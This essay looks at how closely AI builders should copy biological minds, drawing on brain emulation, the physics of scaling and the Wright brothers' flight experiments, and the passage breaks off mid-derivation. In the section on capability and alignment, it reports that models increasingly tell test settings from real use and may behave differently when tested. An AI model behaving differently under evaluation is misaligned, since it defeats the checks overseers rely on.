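# How much copying biological minds helps build safe artificial ones: the evidence from biomimetic engineering

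## What it means to copy a mind, and what is asked of the copy

Biomimetics is engineering that copies solutions from living organisms. Its best-known examples are physical, such as wings, sonar and adhesives, but some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to apply it to minds. The only minds known to be highly capable, and often decent as well, are biological. How closely should an artificial mind copy them?

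*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long review of how brain research might make AI safer, starts from the same observation that humans cope with new situations, explore the world without coming to much harm, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The review traces these properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so an AI builder could in principle copy them. It is much less clear how much else the builder would have to copy. The options range from a single idea to a few structures to the whole brain.

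### Neural networks, training and language models

Most present-day AI uses neural networks, which take their name from biology. A neural network is a program made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each by the strength (the "weight") of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. In a network for images, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to complicated patterns such as faces. These networks bear only a slight resemblance to brains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the units as loosely inspired by biological neurons, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that modern AI architectures differ fundamentally from brains despite the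 similar terminology.

Developers set a network's weights by training it rather than writing them by hand. They feed the network examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first stage is pre-training, which for the largest systems runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that human judges prefer.

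A language model is a neural network that can generate, translate or summarise text. Its developers train it on large amounts of text that people have written, and copy nothing from the writers' brains.

### Five degrees of copying

The least an engineer can take from an organism is an existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done. Human brains, for example, show that a physical object can meet the standard for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition does not specify how the system must work.

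Principle extraction goes further. The engineer finds out why an organism's solution works and builds something different that uses the same principle. The usual example is convolutional networks, a kind of neural network for images. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Hubel and Wiesel mapped the hierarchical organisation of the visual cortex, and how Fukushima and later LeCun turned that hierarchy into an algorithm. The method works only as well as people understand the organism. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, acknowledges a long history of unsuccessful borrowings and suggests that the failures often reflect limited knowledge of biological computation. That explanation is slightly convenient for neuroscience, because it makes each failure a reason to do more neuroscience. Another possible explanation is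 that some of the principles do not suit computers.

Behavioural imitation means training a system to reproduce what people do or write, without copying how their brains produce it. A language model that continues human text is an example.

An engineer can also copy only selected brain structures. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes adding actions, a compositional structure (complex things built from reusable parts) and episodic memory (a store of particular past events) to today's large models, to emulate the mammalian brain. Such work is usually called brain-inspired AI, meaning AI that borrows some features of the brain's structure, learning or motivation. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's aim as replicating the functional rules of the human brain in intelligent models. The label also covers some principle extraction, and the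 border between the two is blurry, because a designer who gives a model an episodic memory may be reproducing a circuit or only the idea of storing events.

The most complete way to copy a mind is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave essentially as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes scanning the brain's structure in detail and building the model from the scan. The nearest thing to an example is a model of a fruit fly's brain that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed in March 2026. It has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses (the junctions between neurons). The model makes a simulated body walk and groom but, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), cannot form a memory.

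Work like this depends on a connectome, a map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a recent one, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is likely a few decades away. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) called close emulation a "quite small minority approach" among people who aim at human-level AI; nearly all the others assumed that they could identify the brain's principles and implement them in ways that suit digital hardware.

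Existence proof, principle extraction, selected structures and whole brain emulation form a scale of how much of the organism's structure ends up in the machine. Behavioural imitation is not on that scale because it copies outputs, and even a very good imitation may contain no brain structure.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person's output and emulating their brain with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone then asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. A model trained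 on the writing of millions of people has far more information, but all of it is still output, and it is an open question how much of the underlying mechanism one can recover from output.

Sandberg and Bostrom's terms for this are simulation, which mimics outward results, and emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics that lead to them. They also give a formal version. Take a system whose state $x(t)$ changes from one moment to the next by a rule $f$, under inputs $I$, while a second rule $g$ turns the state into outputs $O$:

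$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if $F = f$ as well, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do.

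The strict version is hard to apply to brains because they are probably chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. A copy that passes does something the original might well have done, though perhaps not what it actually did.

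Fidelity needs more than one measure. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), which sets out a way of developing general AI with the brain as a reference, lists four: whether the software's static structure matches the brain's, whether each component does the job that the designers ascribe to its biological counterpart, whether its activity resembles recorded neural activity, and how well the whole system performs. It also suggests a more probing test, which is to destroy part of the software and compare the result with the effects of brain injury or mental illness. A language model might perform very well without resembling the brain in any of these other ways.

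The methods also differ in how much understanding they require. Principle extraction cannot start without an explanation of why the organism's solution works, but emulation might not need one. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete database of low-level facts about a brain, together with the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, would be enough, even if nobody could say how those parts add up to intelligence. This is the great attraction of close copying, but it is also a safety concern, because people could end up running a mind they cannot explain. Emulation still requires some understanding, because somebody has to decide which details to leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues count that choice among the field's unresolved questions, since no one yet knows how much depends on, for example, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or the chemicals that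 modulate whole circuits at once.

Researchers disagree about where on this range to aim. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports one argument that the brain is needlessly complex, so AI should take inspiration only from high-level functions such as reasoning. It also reports a reply that observing and implementing those functions directly is unrealistic. Mineault and colleagues frame the choice using neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a brain solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. They expect no single level to be enough for safety. Detailed simulation of the implementation is many years off and computationally wasteful, while copying only the task or the algorithm may miss the details that make brains robust.

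### Capability and alignment

Engineers who copy a wing want lift, but people who want to copy a mind usually want both capability and alignment, and they often treat the two as one. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of whether it does what people want. Alignment is the match between what the system pursues and what the people it serves want or value. A program can be resourceful and still pursue something its users would reject, or reliably work toward what they want but be too clumsy to do it well. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) compares AI with aeroplanes and birds, a comparison that bears mostly on capability.

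An accurate copy of a human mind would not necessarily be safe. Mineault and colleagues concede that people wage war, favour their own families and factions, and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. Copying an admirable person (they mention Gandhi) would not solve the problem, because a copy that gets physical details wrong, or has different experiences, may turn out differently, much as identical twins do. They propose copying selectively, keeping the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation while leaving out the known faults. This assumes that the good properties can be separated from the bad ones, which nobody has shown, and some writers on emulation hold that partial copies are the most dangerous kind.

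*International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in its definition of alignment that the relevant intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An emulated person would have their own aims, which might be humane and still differ from those of whoever runs the computer.

"Safety" covers more than alignment. Mineault and colleagues sort technical safety problems into three groups: robustness (responding safely to unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people mean, even when their instructions are ambiguous) and assurance (being able to verify that the system works as intended). Robustness overlaps heavily with capability, since a self-driving car that can handle fog is both safer and a better driver. Specification is much closer to alignment. A feature borrowed from the brain might help with one and not the other, or it might increase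 a system's capability faster than its safety. Mineault and colleagues therefore prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but that preference can be hard to apply. Episodic memory, for example, could make a system's behaviour easier to trace to particular past events, but it would presumably also make the system better at long and complicated projects, including ones people don't want it to pursue.

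Capability is also easier to check than aims, because an engineer can usually find out whether a function works by running it. Aims show up partly in situations that no one has tried yet, and a system may behave differently when it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models distinguishing test settings from real use had become more common over the preceding year.

### Kinds of evidence

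Nobody has built a mind by each of these methods and compared the results, so the evidence on how closely to copy biological minds is indirect. Much of it comes from machines that have no goals.

A historical case shows what happened once. The record of the aeroplane can establish what its inventors took from birds and what they dropped, but not that another route would have failed, much less that builders of other machines should do the same. A survey of biomimetic products can show how many copy an organism closely and how many take only a principle, but it covers only what the researcher managed to find, and abandoned projects leave few traces.

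Experiments can show cause. If researchers give a biological feature to one set of networks, withhold it from another and keep everything else the same, they can attribute any difference in the results to that feature. They can also test the effect of showing designers a biological example before they start work by comparing them with designers who don't see one. But an effect found this way may not hold in a much larger system or outside the laboratory. Observing a working system, whether a fly model or a language model in daily use, gives direct evidence of how that system behaves, but only under the conditions in which people have watched it, and it seldom isolates a cause.

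The remaining evidence is theory and argument. A theory of why organisms and machines arrive at different solutions makes predictions that hold if its assumptions do, and an argument's conclusion can follow from its premises even if those premises are false. There is little other evidence about emulated human minds, because none exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similarly uneven evidence about AI risks in general, with robust empirical evidence for some present harms, but mainly modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for many future ones.

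Sandberg and Bostrom called brain emulation "currently only a theoretical technology" and adopted Nick Szabo's rule for such technologies. Under this rule, designers should list the assumptions that no laboratory has tested and propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, and nobody should treat a proposal without such a list as credible for any important decision.

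## Why an organism's solution may or may not suit a machine

Engineers who copy organisms often assume that a design that works well for an animal or plant will also work well for a machine. This assumption belongs on a list like Szabo's. Evolutionary theory and physics suggest where it should hold and where it should fail, but evidence from actual machines can contradict these predictions.

In *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998), the Duke University biologist Steven Vogel asked why organisms and people design things so differently when both build with the same earthly materials, in the same air and water and under the same gravity. People favour right angles and wheels, while organisms are mostly rounded and have almost no wheels. According to the website Science Book a Day's description of the book (2017), Vogel argued that physical law, size and convenience of construction together determine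 both kinds of design.

### Limits of natural selection as a designer

Natural selection spreads inherited traits that help organisms leave more offspring. It can only modify what a lineage already has. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) objected to comparing selection to an engineer. He pointed out that an engineer has a plan and does not have to start from an older structure. The electric bulb, for example, does not derive from the candle.

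Evolution can reach a new design only through intermediate versions that survive and breed. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers* (Wong, Baliga and Harvey, 2026) compares evolution step by step with the optimisation programs that engineers use. These programs can jump between very different designs and use information from designs that fail. An animal that dies before breeding passes nothing on, so if half-formed wings had been a handicap, wings might never have evolved.

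Some animals are constrained by their ancestry. Mammals cannot grow feathers, so bats fly on skin stretched over long fingers. Dolphins evolved a fish-like shape but kept the lungs of their land-living ancestors, so they must surface to breathe. Fish and Beneski (2014), in *Evolution and Bio-Inspired Design*, report that an animal swimming at the surface experiences up to five times as much drag as a submerged one. A designer can copy the dolphin's shape for an underwater vehicle that does not need to surface for air.

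Organisms also have to grow their parts from substances that living cells can make at moderate temperatures. Vogel's *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003) lists useful things that organisms never or hardly ever produce, including metal parts, woven cloth, heat engines, and wheels on axles above microscopic size. Their absence in organisms isn't evidence against using them in machines. Fish and Beneski attribute the lack of wheels to animal joints, which can't turn full circle because muscles and ligaments have to cross them. Vogel also compared materials by stiffness and by toughness, the energy it takes to break them. Stiff living materials tend not to be tough, and tough ones tend not to be stiff, but many manufactured materials escape that trade-off by a wide margin.

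Living tissue repairs itself, which is a large advantage. Machines generally don't, and this is one reason engineers choose hard, durable materials. If engineers copy a soft joint but not the healing that maintains it, the joint may wear out.

A third limit is that most parts of an organism have several jobs. Fish and Beneski give the example of a migrating fish's muscle. Red muscle is efficient and can work for hours, but most of the fish's muscle is white, which tires quickly and is dead weight on a long journey. The fish carries it for the few moments when it has to catch prey or escape. A survey robot has no predators, so a builder who copied the fish's proportions would add weight for an escape system the robot doesn't need.

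Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring under the conditions of the time. Wong and colleagues quote an 1857 letter in which Darwin wrote that organisms are "only perfect enough to struggle with their competitors". A trait can persist because it attracts mates or because rivals are no better, and neither is a reason to build it into a machine.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who also wrote the report on brain emulation, arrived at a similar list by asking when people should expect to improve on the evolved human body. According to *evolution heuristic*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, they named three circumstances: the environment has changed since the trait evolved, people want something other than genetic success, or technology can do what selection could not. All three usually apply to a machine to some degree, because it works in a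 new setting, serves its owner's purposes, and uses materials no cell can make.

Vogel argued that organisms are worth studying because their technology is so unlike ours. Engineers usually make things stiff, for example, while many organisms avoid damage by bending or twisting. A daffodil's stem twists easily, so in a breeze the flower swings round to face downwind, where it has 30% less drag than when facing the wind. Vogel expected ideas of this sort to yield more than close imitation, which, he wrote, "has had no glorious history".

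### How size changes the physics

Even a design that is excellent for the organism may fail at another size, because the forces on it do not all grow at the same rate. For anything that moves through air or water, the usual measure is the Reynolds number, which compares two effects in the fluid. Inertia keeps the fluid moving, and viscosity, its internal friction, slows it down. For an object of length $L$ travelling at speed $v$ through a fluid of density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$, the inertial forces grow roughly as $\rho v^2L^2$ and the viscous forces as $\mu vL$. Their ratio is

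$$Re = \frac{\rho v^2L^2}{\mu vL} = \frac{vL}{\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu}{\rho}$$

where $\nu$ is the kinematic viscosity, about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ m²/s for air near the ground and $3.9\times10^{-5}$ m²/s in the thin air where airliners cruise. Taking $L$ as the width of the wing from front to back, round figures for three fliers give:

| | Air speed over wing | Wing width | Reynolds number | Mass | Wing area | Wing loading |
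|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 2 m/s (beating wing) | 0.8 mm | about 100 | 1 mg | 4 mm² | 0.25 kg/m² |
| Pigeon | 15 m/s | 10 cm | 100,000 | 0.35 kg | 0.063 m² | 5.6 kg/m² |
| Medium airliner | 230 m/s | 4 m | about 24 million | 75,000 kg | 122 m² | 615 kg/m² |

At a Reynolds number of 100, viscosity affects the whole flow, and the fly's wing drags a thick layer of air along with it. On an airliner, viscosity matters mainly in a thin layer near the skin. The smooth profile that gives the airliner's wing so much lift for so little drag would do little for a fly. Birds are in between. Lees, Dimitriadis and Nudds (2016), in *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings*, describe birds' Reynolds numbers as lower than those of most aircraft and transitional, a range in which the flow can be either smooth or turbulent.

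Weight causes the other difficulty. Multiply every length of an object by $k$, and its areas grow by $k^2$ but its volume, and with it its mass, by $k^3$. This is the square-cube law. Wing loading, the mass that each square metre of wing has to carry, therefore grows by $k$. In level flight the lift has to equal the weight $W$:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S C_L \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\rho\, C_L}\cdot\frac{W}{S}}$$

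Here $S$ is the wing area, and $C_L$ is a number that depends mostly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. If the shape and angle stay the same, the necessary speed grows as $\sqrt{k}$.

A pigeon made sixty times as large in every dimension would weigh about 75 tonnes, as much as the airliner, and its wing loading would rise from 5.6 to about 333 kg/m². To stay up in equally dense air, it would have to fly nearly eight times as fast, at about 116 m/s. To keep the same flow pattern around its wings, it would need the same Reynolds number, and so would have to fly at a sixtieth of its original speed, or 0.25 m/s. It can't do both, so even a perfect enlargement of the wing can't fly in the flow conditions in which the original worked.

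The giant bird's body fails too. Muscle strength depends on cross-section, which grows as $k^2$, so the giant's muscles are sixty times weaker relative to its weight. The bending load on the wing bones grows as $k^4$, because the force grows with the weight and acts on a longer lever, but their resistance to bending grows only as $k^3$, so the bones are under sixty times the stress. According to *Against Biomimicry*, a reader's summary of Vogel's book, Vogel gave size as the reason propellers and jets suit heavy aircraft better than flapping does. Small flapping robots avoid much of this problem.

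Size also matters outside flight. Zimmer (1998), reviewing the book for *Discover*, repeats Vogel's warning against making parachute cords from spider silk. The silk heats up as it stretches. A thread thin enough for a spider loses the heat at once, but a thick cord has less surface for its volume, so it loses heat more slowly and might snap. Enlarging a water strider would not produce a useful ship either, because, as Fish and Beneski note, the insect stands on the surface tension of a pond, while a ship floats by displacing water.

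### When close copying should pay

How well a design performs depends on its scale, its materials and the job it has to do. An organism is evidence that its design works well enough for survival with one combination of these. An engineer who copies the design exactly and keeps the same combination can expect similar performance without knowing anything else about what determines it. If the engineer changes the scale, materials or job, that evidence no longer covers the machine, and the engineer has to know how the change affects performance.

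Close copying should therefore be worthwhile when the machine is about as large as the organism, is made of similar materials and does the same job. The daffodil shows why materials matter. Vogel measured how easily structures twist compared with how easily they bend. The ratio is about 1.2 for a round metal rod and 13 for the daffodil stem, and he attributed most of the difference to the stem's material and little to its shape. A steel copy of the shape would lose most of the effect. An engineer who understood the principle could instead use an I-beam, which looks nothing like a stem but also twists easily.

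A machine built at an animal's scale may still not perform as well as the animal. Fish and Beneski describe two swimming robots, called MantaBots, that teams at Princeton University and the University of Virginia modelled on rays. Rays are about as large and as fast as the underwater vehicles that engineers want, so scale was not an obstacle. But the robots were made of different materials from a ray. One team moved a plastic fin with motor-driven metal rods, and the other used struts and cables. Both robots could swim and manoeuvre, but they swam at just over half a body length per second, compared with 0.8 for a manta ray. Swimming is most efficient when the Strouhal number, which is the flapping frequency times the height of the stroke, divided by the swimming speed, is between about 0.2 and 0.4. The robots' values were 0.6 and 1.6. Their fins also beat more symmetrically than a living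 ray's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the shortfall came from the materials.

The remaining condition is that nobody yet understands how the solution works. Ignorance does nothing to make a copy perform better, but it rules out principle extraction. It also favours copying everything, because the copier cannot tell which parts matter. Suppose a solution has 100 parts, of which 10 are indispensable, and the engineer saves effort by leaving out 20 at random. The chance that all ten indispensable parts survive is

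$$\binom{90}{20}\Big/\binom{100}{20} \approx 0.095$$

or less than one in ten. Leaving out only five parts raises it to about 58%. Real engineers guess better than this, and a missing part may weaken a machine without stopping it, but the chance always falls as the number of indispensable parts rises. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), make a related point about living bodies, where interventions in complex evolved systems that people poorly understand often fail or backfire.

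The drawbacks of a complete copy are that it includes everything that served the organism's other needs, like the fish's white muscle, and that it has to be accurate in details whose importance nobody knows. The other three conditions also become stricter when an engineer doesn't know why a structure works, because the engineer can't tell whether a new material will spoil it. But a complete copy that works is useful for finding out why. The engineer can remove one part at a time and see what fails, although this misses parts that back each other up. Copying everything is therefore most attractive at the start of a project, and less so as understanding improves.

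Principle extraction should be worthwhile under the opposite conditions, when the machine differs from the organism in size or materials, the engineer wants only one of the organism's several functions, and somebody knows what produces that function. That knowledge is easy to overestimate. In *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design*, a review of medical materials, Polašek (2026) observes that in weak biomimetic projects nobody proves that the copied feature causes the effect.

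Polašek proposes asking how many components must work together to produce the function. Mussel glue depends largely on the chemistry of a few proteins, which chemists can reproduce without the mussel. A salamander's ability to regrow a leg depends on the whole animal, so there is no separate piece to extract, and Polašek advises looking for a smaller unit within it. Nobody can isolate the principle behind a function like this, and a faithful copy would have to include almost the whole organism.

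### What long testing does and does not establish

Advocates of biomimetics reply that evolution has tested its designs for far longer than any engineer could. In a moderate version of this argument, *Bioinspired Design in Research* acknowledges that evolution was not heading for an optimum, but treats more than 400 million years of fish evolution as a series of prototypes with varying, measurable success at feeding, escaping and breeding.

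A living species shows that its design works as part of a whole animal in the conditions its ancestors met, including many that an engineer would not think to test. It doesn't show that the design is the best available. Metal wings and propellers were never among the alternatives, and natural selection favored whole animals that left more offspring, so its results are little evidence of how well a design meets a different standard.

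The fact that a solution evolved several times independently may be better evidence for copying it than how long it has lasted. Polašek argues that when distant lineages evolve the same mechanism, physics or chemistry probably limited the options, and engineers face the same physics and chemistry. He adds that related animals may also converge because they share a developmental toolkit. Insect wings suggest that this caution is needed. In *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) generated 494 possible wing outlines, discarded the geometrically impossible ones and scored the rest on drag, lift and resistance to breaking. They then placed the forewings of 298 wasps, bees, ants and sawflies among these outlines. The insects had evolved similar shapes many times, yet most scored only between 0.4 and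 0.7 on a scale where 1 is the best achievable trade-off among the three.

Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, compared the wing outlines of 1,139 birds with theoretical optima, using measures of the energy needed for travel, manoeuvrability, agility and the effect of the wingtip. Hoverers, divers and aerial hunters had wings close to the best possible outlines, and the aerial hunters' wings were on average more than 90% similar to the optimum for their way of flying. Many perching birds fell short of the optimum on every measure and every combination of measures.

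A wing's low score may reflect a gap in the scoring. Neither study could account for body weight, and both judged a flat, fully spread wing, although birds also fold their wings and some use them for display. But a bird's other needs don't matter to an engineer who wants only the function that the researchers scored. The results also suggest that evolution's long testing deserves most trust where survival depended heavily on what the engineer wants. A swift's wing is a good model for agile flight, but an albatross's is a less reliable guide to energy-efficient long-distance flight, because even the longest and narrowest wings in the sample fell well short of the best outline for it. This may be because an albatross also has to take off and to land at its nest.

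## Aviation from bird study to powered flight and flapping robots

People who tried to fly before 1903 copied birds and bats to different degrees. Some built flapping wings, others kept the shape of the wing but not its motion, and Wilbur and Orville Wright kept little more than a few principles. We can often tell what the brothers learned from birds and what they had to measure themselves, because they left letters and papers written during the work.

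### From flapping wings to gliders

The earliest designers mostly copied flapping. In the late fifteenth century, Leonardo da Vinci drew machines in which the pilot would beat large wings with his own muscles. In a 1680 book, the Italian physiologist Giovanni Borelli compared the muscles of birds and people and concluded that people were too weak to fly this way. Muscle strength grows more slowly than weight, so people's larger size puts them at a disadvantage. Flight muscle also makes up a large share of a bird's body.

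A bird's wingbeat both holds the bird up and drives it forward. George Cayley, an English landowner, noticed that large birds can skim along without beating their wings once they are moving fast, which meant that a machine could use separate parts for lift and thrust. In 1799 he engraved on a silver disc a craft with a fixed wing for lift, paddles for thrust and a tail for steering, and he published the theory in 1809 and 1810. This is an early case of principle extraction. Once lift no longer depended on flapping, a designer could use an engine and a propeller for thrust, which no bird has.

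The French engineer Clément Ader combined a propeller with a much closer copy of an animal's wing. His steam-powered *Éole* of 1890 had jointed wings like a bat's. It left the ground for about 50 metres, at a height of roughly 20 centimetres, but Ader had no effective way of balancing it. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright dismiss a later machine of his, which the French government paid for, as a failure. Ader had copied a bat's wings but not the constant adjustments a bat makes to them in flight.

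Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the air forces on curved surfaces shaped like birds' wings. On a flat plate, the air pushes at right angles to the surface, so tilting the plate to get lift also tilts the push backwards and produces drag. Lilienthal discovered that on a curved surface the push can lean forward of the perpendicular, which gives more lift for less drag. The Wrights later confirmed this with a 108-pound glider held in the wind at 13 degrees. A perpendicular push would have given the wings alone just over 24 pounds of drag, but they measured only 23 pounds for the whole machine.

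Lilienthal then built gliders and learned to fly them. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright credited him with some two thousand flights, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet (300 metres), and said he had probably contributed more than any other man to solving the problem of flight. Lilienthal had not given up on flapping, and he also built machines with moving wingtips that he hoped would supply thrust. He balanced by swinging his body, and he died after a fall in 1896. Wilbur thought this method of control inadequate, but he acknowledged that a weak structure might have caused the accident.

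### What the Wrights took from buzzards

The Wrights made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, and took up flying after reading of Lilienthal's death. They estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, about ten seconds at a time, and they argued that nobody would ride a bicycle through a crowded street after so little practice. They also believed that other inventors had worked on the wrong problem. Wilbur told an audience in 1901 that wings and engines were already good enough, but that nobody could balance and steer the machine in flight.

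Swinging the body would not be enough to control a larger machine. A pilot can move only his own weight, and only a short way, while the force of a gust on a glider grows with the area of the wings and the square of the wind speed. The brothers wanted a control that used the wind itself, so that its strength would grow in the same proportion as the disturbance.

Wilbur described such a control in a letter of 13 May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. He told Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had built some of the best gliders of the time, that buzzards tipped over by a gust seemed to right themselves by twisting their wingtips. With the rear edge of one tip turned up and the other down, the bird "becomes an animated windmill" and rolls about the line from its head to its tail. Wilbur thought birds also drew in one wing to reduce its area, but he judged the difference in angle more important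 and copied only that.

Wilbur Wright found a way to twist a glider's wings without copying the bird's anatomy. The glider had two wings, one above the other, joined by struts and wires into a long box. Wilbur left out the wires that kept the upper wing from sliding forward and backward over the lower one, so the pilot could twist the whole box by pulling one end of the upper wing forward and pushing the other end back. He suggested that Chanute try the movement on a cardboard tube. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) recounts that Wilbur hit on the arrangement by accident, while fiddling with an inner-tube box as he talked to a customer. The brothers tried the technique, which became known as wing warping, on a kite in 1899 (see the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*).

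Warping by itself turned out to be dangerous. When the brothers began gliding freely in 1901, the wing set at the larger angle sometimes sank when it should have risen. The larger angle also increased that wing's drag, which slowed it so much that it lost more lift than the angle had added. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the problem worse, and the brothers eventually solved it with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping. Buzzards have no vertical rudder, and Wilbur did not mention the problem in his letter about them. The brothersّ discovered it by flying. A related fault, which could tip the machine over in a turn, lasted until September 1905.

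The Wrights were also willing to drop features that birds have. They left the tail off their first gliders because they thought tails caused more problems than they solved. Most earlier designers had tried to make machines right themselves, for instance by setting the wings in a shallow V. This worked in calm air but kept the machine rocking in wind. The Wrights built a glider with no tendency to right itself and left the balancing to the pilot.

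### An error in the lift calculation

For the size of their wings the brothers at first relied on published figures. Designers in 1900 calculated lift from

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

where $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the area of the wings in square feet and $V$ the speed of the air in miles per hour. The number $k$, Smeaton's coefficient, is the push of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot that faces it squarely. $C$ is the wing's lift as a fraction of the push on such a plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and angle.

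The glider of 1901 had 308 square feet of wing, roughly twice as much as Lilienthal's. The Wrights meant to fly it as a kite in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, with the wings at three degrees, for which Lilienthal's table gave $C = 0.545$. With the accepted value of $k$, the calculation was

$$L = 0.005 \times 308 \times 17^2 \times 0.545 \approx 243 \text{ pounds}$$

which just covered the 240 pounds of the machine and its pilot. But the glider would not lift even its own 100 pounds at that angle. Wilbur put the real lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds.

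Smeaton's coefficient was one reason. According to NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, the brothers found that 0.0033 fitted their data better than 0.005, and the modern value is 0.00326. With 0.0033 the same calculation gives 160 pounds. The old coefficient had therefore overstated the lift by about half, but 160 pounds is still twice what the glider produced. In his 1901 lecture Wilbur named two further suspects. He thought that the wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, and that Lilienthal's $C$ was nearly 50 per cent greater than the brothers' own first measurements indicated. Applying the three corrections one after another gives:

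| Figures used | $k$ | $V$ (mph) | $C$ | Calculated lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0.005 | 17 | 0.545 | 243 lb |
| Corrected coefficient | 0.0033 | 17 | 0.545 | 160 lb |
| Corrected wind speed as well | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.545 | 121 lb |
| Corrected $C$ as well | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.363 | 81 lb |

The close agreement at the end is partly luck, since Wilbur's percentages were rough and the sum leaves out the lift that two wings lose when one sits above the other. The sum still shows that no single wrong number was responsible.

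The coefficient came from work on mills that John Smeaton published in 1759. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission overstates its acceptance by describing it as unquestioned for almost 150 years. A second NASA page reports published values between 0.0027 and 0.005, and Wright (1901), in a letter to Chanute of 26 September, mentions that the physicist Samuel Langley and the US Weather Bureau had both arrived at about 0.0032. Better figures existed, but the brothers had followed Lilienthal, who used 0.005.

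The Wright brothers next tested Lilienthal's table. They laid a bicycle wheel on its side and mounted a curved surface and a smaller flat plate on it, so that the air pushed them in opposite directions around the wheel. According to the table, the curved surface should have balanced the plate at 5 degrees to the wind, but Wilbur Wright told Chanute in October 1901 that it took 18 degrees. The brothers then built a wind tunnel containing a balance that compared the lift of a small model wing with the push on a flat plate. They tabulated results for nearly 50 shapes, each at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees.

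The Wright brothers measured more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which was so odd that they doubted their instruments. If the reading was right, a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart would not stay pointed straight into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further around. It would settle with the plates at about 30 and 50 degrees. They built the vane, and it settled at those angles.

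The tunnel tests also showed that Lilienthal deserved little of the blame. According to NASA, his figures were right for his own short, rounded wing but did not apply to the long, thin, rectangular wings that the Wrights had built. The brothers had used his figures without knowing how a wing's shape affected them. They could not have learned this by watching birds, because a bird in flight changes the shape, angle and speed of its wings all at once, while an experimenter with a wind tunnel can change one at a time. The brothers designed their 1902 glider from their own tables, and it made nearly 1,000 flights that autumn, some against winds of 36 miles an hour.

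### Propellers and the first powered flights

Nothing in a bird corresponds to a propeller, and the Wrights expected to borrow the theory of one from ship designers. Marine engineers turned out to have only rules of thumb. The brothers therefore treated a propeller as a set of wings moving along a spiral. Consider a thin slice of the blade at a distance $r$ from the shaft. If the propeller turns at a rate $\omega$ while the aircraft moves forward at speed $v$, the slice meets the air at a speed $u$ and at an angle $\varphi$ to the plane in which the propeller turns:

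$$u = \sqrt{v^2 + (\omega r)^2}, \qquad \tan\varphi = \frac{v}{\omega r}$$

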